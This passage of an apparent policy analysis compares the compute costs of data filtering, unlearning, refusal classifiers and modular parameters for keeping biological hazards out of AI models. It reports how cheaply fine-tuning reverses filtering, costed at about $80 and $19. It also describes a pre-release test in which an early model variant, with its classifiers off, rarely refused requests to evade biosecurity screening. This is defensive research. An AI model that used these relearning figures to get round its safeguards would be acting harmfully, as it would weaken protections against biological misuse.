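| Hazard found after training, private weights | Light unlearning, refusals and monitoring | 0.0004% for light unlearning, against 101% for retraining | How often attackers get past these safeguards |
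| Hazard found after training, weights to be released | Filter and retrain | 101% for retraining, against 80–107% for UNDO | Compute for a robust method that works on a large model |
| Model to be distilled anyway | Unlearn the teacher first | Extra compute of 0.004% | The student's fine-tuning resistance |

When a developer knows the hazard and plans to publish the weights, p is close to 1 and even the highest overhead for filtering is less than a quarter of the lowest figure for later removal. Filtering's weak point is durability. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of protein-sequence models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at several tasks involving viral proteins, especially those from viruses that infect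 humans, and the effect grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the removed virus families then restored the lost performance, using about $80 of H100 time even for the largest models.

That result matters for real releases. Maiwald and colleagues note that the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two biological models with public weights, left viral data out of training. Developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason why publishing weights is acceptable, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

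The $80 figure does not apply directly to language models. At $3 per GPU-hour and the speed of the original training run, the 300-million-token attack that O'Brien and colleagues' filter withstood would cost about $19. That attacker's main obstacle is finding the text, whereas anyone can download viral protein sequences from public databases. If an attacker can easily get the removed material, filtering does little to justify releasing the weights. Light unlearning would not justify it either, since it takes even less training to undo. The developer would have to add a stronger safeguard or keep the weights private.

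If the weights stay private, most of the extra protection from retraining would go unused. Safeguards around the model are also quick to repair. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable in biology. With the separate biological classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request. The whole assessment took 18 days. The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests from the start.

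Safeguards can also be too strict, and a developer can correct that without retraining. Claude Fable 5 passes some biology questions to a less capable model. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced an update that made this happen about 85% less often in the company's tests.

Monitoring uses compute for as long as the model is in service. A classifier with 3% as many parameters as the model adds about 3% to the compute for each token it checks. The classifier's total compute would equal 80% of the training compute once the model had processed 80 times as many tokens as in training. A heavily used model might process that many, but retraining would save this compute only if the developer had no other hazard to monitor.

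If the developer finds the hazard after training and still wants to publish the weights, the two robust options take similar amounts of compute. UNDO could save up to 21 units out of 100 compared with filtering and retraining, or use 6 more. It has shown full resistance only in models with up to 300 million parameters, so that saving does not justify the risk. The choice would change if UNDO matched filtering on a large model at the 27–47% estimated in the Gemma calculation. The developer can also keep the existing model private and filter the data for the next one, which avoids a second training run now.

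A developer who already plans to distil a 70-billion-parameter model into a 7-billion-parameter one can apply unlearning to the teacher first with almost no extra compute. Retraining the teacher on 1.4 trillion filtered tokens would take more than 20 times the compute of the distillation run. But the student's resistance to relearning can depend on which light unlearning method the developer uses. One of UNDO's authors reported that in the arithmetic task, students of a teacher treated with RMU were less resistant than students of teachers treated with the other methods. If the student relearns too easily, the developer can train a 7-billion-parameter model directly on filtered text. Without a teacher, each token takes 23% as much compute as in distillation, although the model may need more tokens to become as capable.

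### Two versions of one model

Some developers want a restricted version for the public and a full version for vetted users. Taking an ordinary training run as 100 units, the main plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Compute for both versions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs, one of them filtered | 201 | Uses the most compute |
| One run with removable parameters | About 106 | General ability suffers slightly in both versions |
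| Filter, then add the removed text back | About 103 | The full version may learn the subject less well |
| One unfiltered model with two sets of safeguards | About 100, plus monitoring | The weights must stay private |

The 106 units come from a test by Roland and colleagues on children's stories, using a model with 26 million parameters. They gave each layer a large core and one small module for each of four story topics. Text on a topic always updated that topic's module but updated the core only 30% of the time. With the modules for unwanted topics switched off, the model's general performance matched that of an ordinary model trained with 94% of the compute. For models trained separately on filtered data, the figure was 96%. Making up the lost 6% takes about 100 ÷ 0.94 = 106 units.

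The modular method's advantage over filtering grows with the number of versions. The test covered five versions, one with no extra topic and one for each of the four topics. Filtering needed a separate training run for each version, while the modular method needed one run in total. In another test, Roland and colleagues raised the number of topics from 4 to 20 while keeping the total amount of training text fixed. General performance stayed level with that of an ordinary model trained on about 88% of the compute, which would put the compute required near 114 units. All the versions can also run from one deployed model, which saves memory when few people use some of them. A developer that publishes the restricted version has to delete the modules from the files, because otherwise anyone could switch them back on.

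*Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) describes a related design for mixture-of-experts models. It adds 32 private experts to a public Qwen model and leaves the original parameters unchanged. In tests, users without permission never activated a private expert, and restoring permission brought back the same behaviour. The method does not restrict anything already encoded in the public parameters, so a developer can use it to add a restricted ability but not to remove one that the model learned in pretraining.

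Rathi and Radford suggest the third plan, in which a developer trains on filtered data and later trains the removed material back in for trusted users. They expect this to be reasonably efficient for the developer because filtering has most of its effect early in training. Suppose the filter removes 1% of the text, and the developer later trains once on the removed text, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text so the model doesn't forget other things. This extra training takes about 2 units, on top of 101 for the filtered run.

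Shilov and colleagues are more doubtful, citing evidence that a model may learn less from text in fine-tuning than from the same text in pretraining. Roland and colleagues tested a version of the plan on models with 800 million parameters. They added each subject back by training a small set of extra parameters. When the training text was fully labelled, the plan worked about as well as their modules or separate filtered runs. When some of the sensitive text had no label, the modules removed the unwanted abilities far better than either filtering or the plan.

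Adding the text back also raises a question about resistance, since an attacker could train on the same material. The developer's advantage is that it already has the text. An outsider would have to find it, and 1% of the data in O'Brien and colleagues' run would be about 5 billion tokens.

### What developers disclose

Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers do some basic safety filtering of their training data. The public documents from 2026 confirm that OpenAI and Anthropic filter, but the documents contain too little detail to calculate an overhead.

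Anthropic uses the fourth plan. Its June 2026 system card, a document covering a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations with the same weights. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to vetted partners who defend critical software, and put Fable 5 on general release with extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. It followed the same approach with Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, according to its September *System Card* (2026). The June card mentions several methods for cleaning and filtering training data, including removing duplicates and classification, but gives no figure for compute. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the models' parameter count, architecture and training data as undisclosed, so outsiders cannot estimate the baseline either.

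OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on data filtering, which mentions a processing pipeline and the reduction of personal information. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form published for the EU, gives more detail. It puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens, "filtered for quality and safety", and lists keyword rules, matching against known files and classifiers among the possible measures for excluding illegal content. The form has no field for how much text a filter removed or how much compute it used, and OpenAI does not provide either figure.

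The token count allows a rough estimate. If OpenAI ran a filter like O'Brien and colleagues' over 10 trillion tokens, and the classifier again scanned 18% of them, the scanning would take about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs. On H100s running at a tenth of their rated speed, that is about 4,000 GPU-hours, or $12,000 at $3 an hour. If the scanning ran as slowly as O'Brien and colleagues' did, it would take about 53,000 GPU-hours and cost about $160,000.
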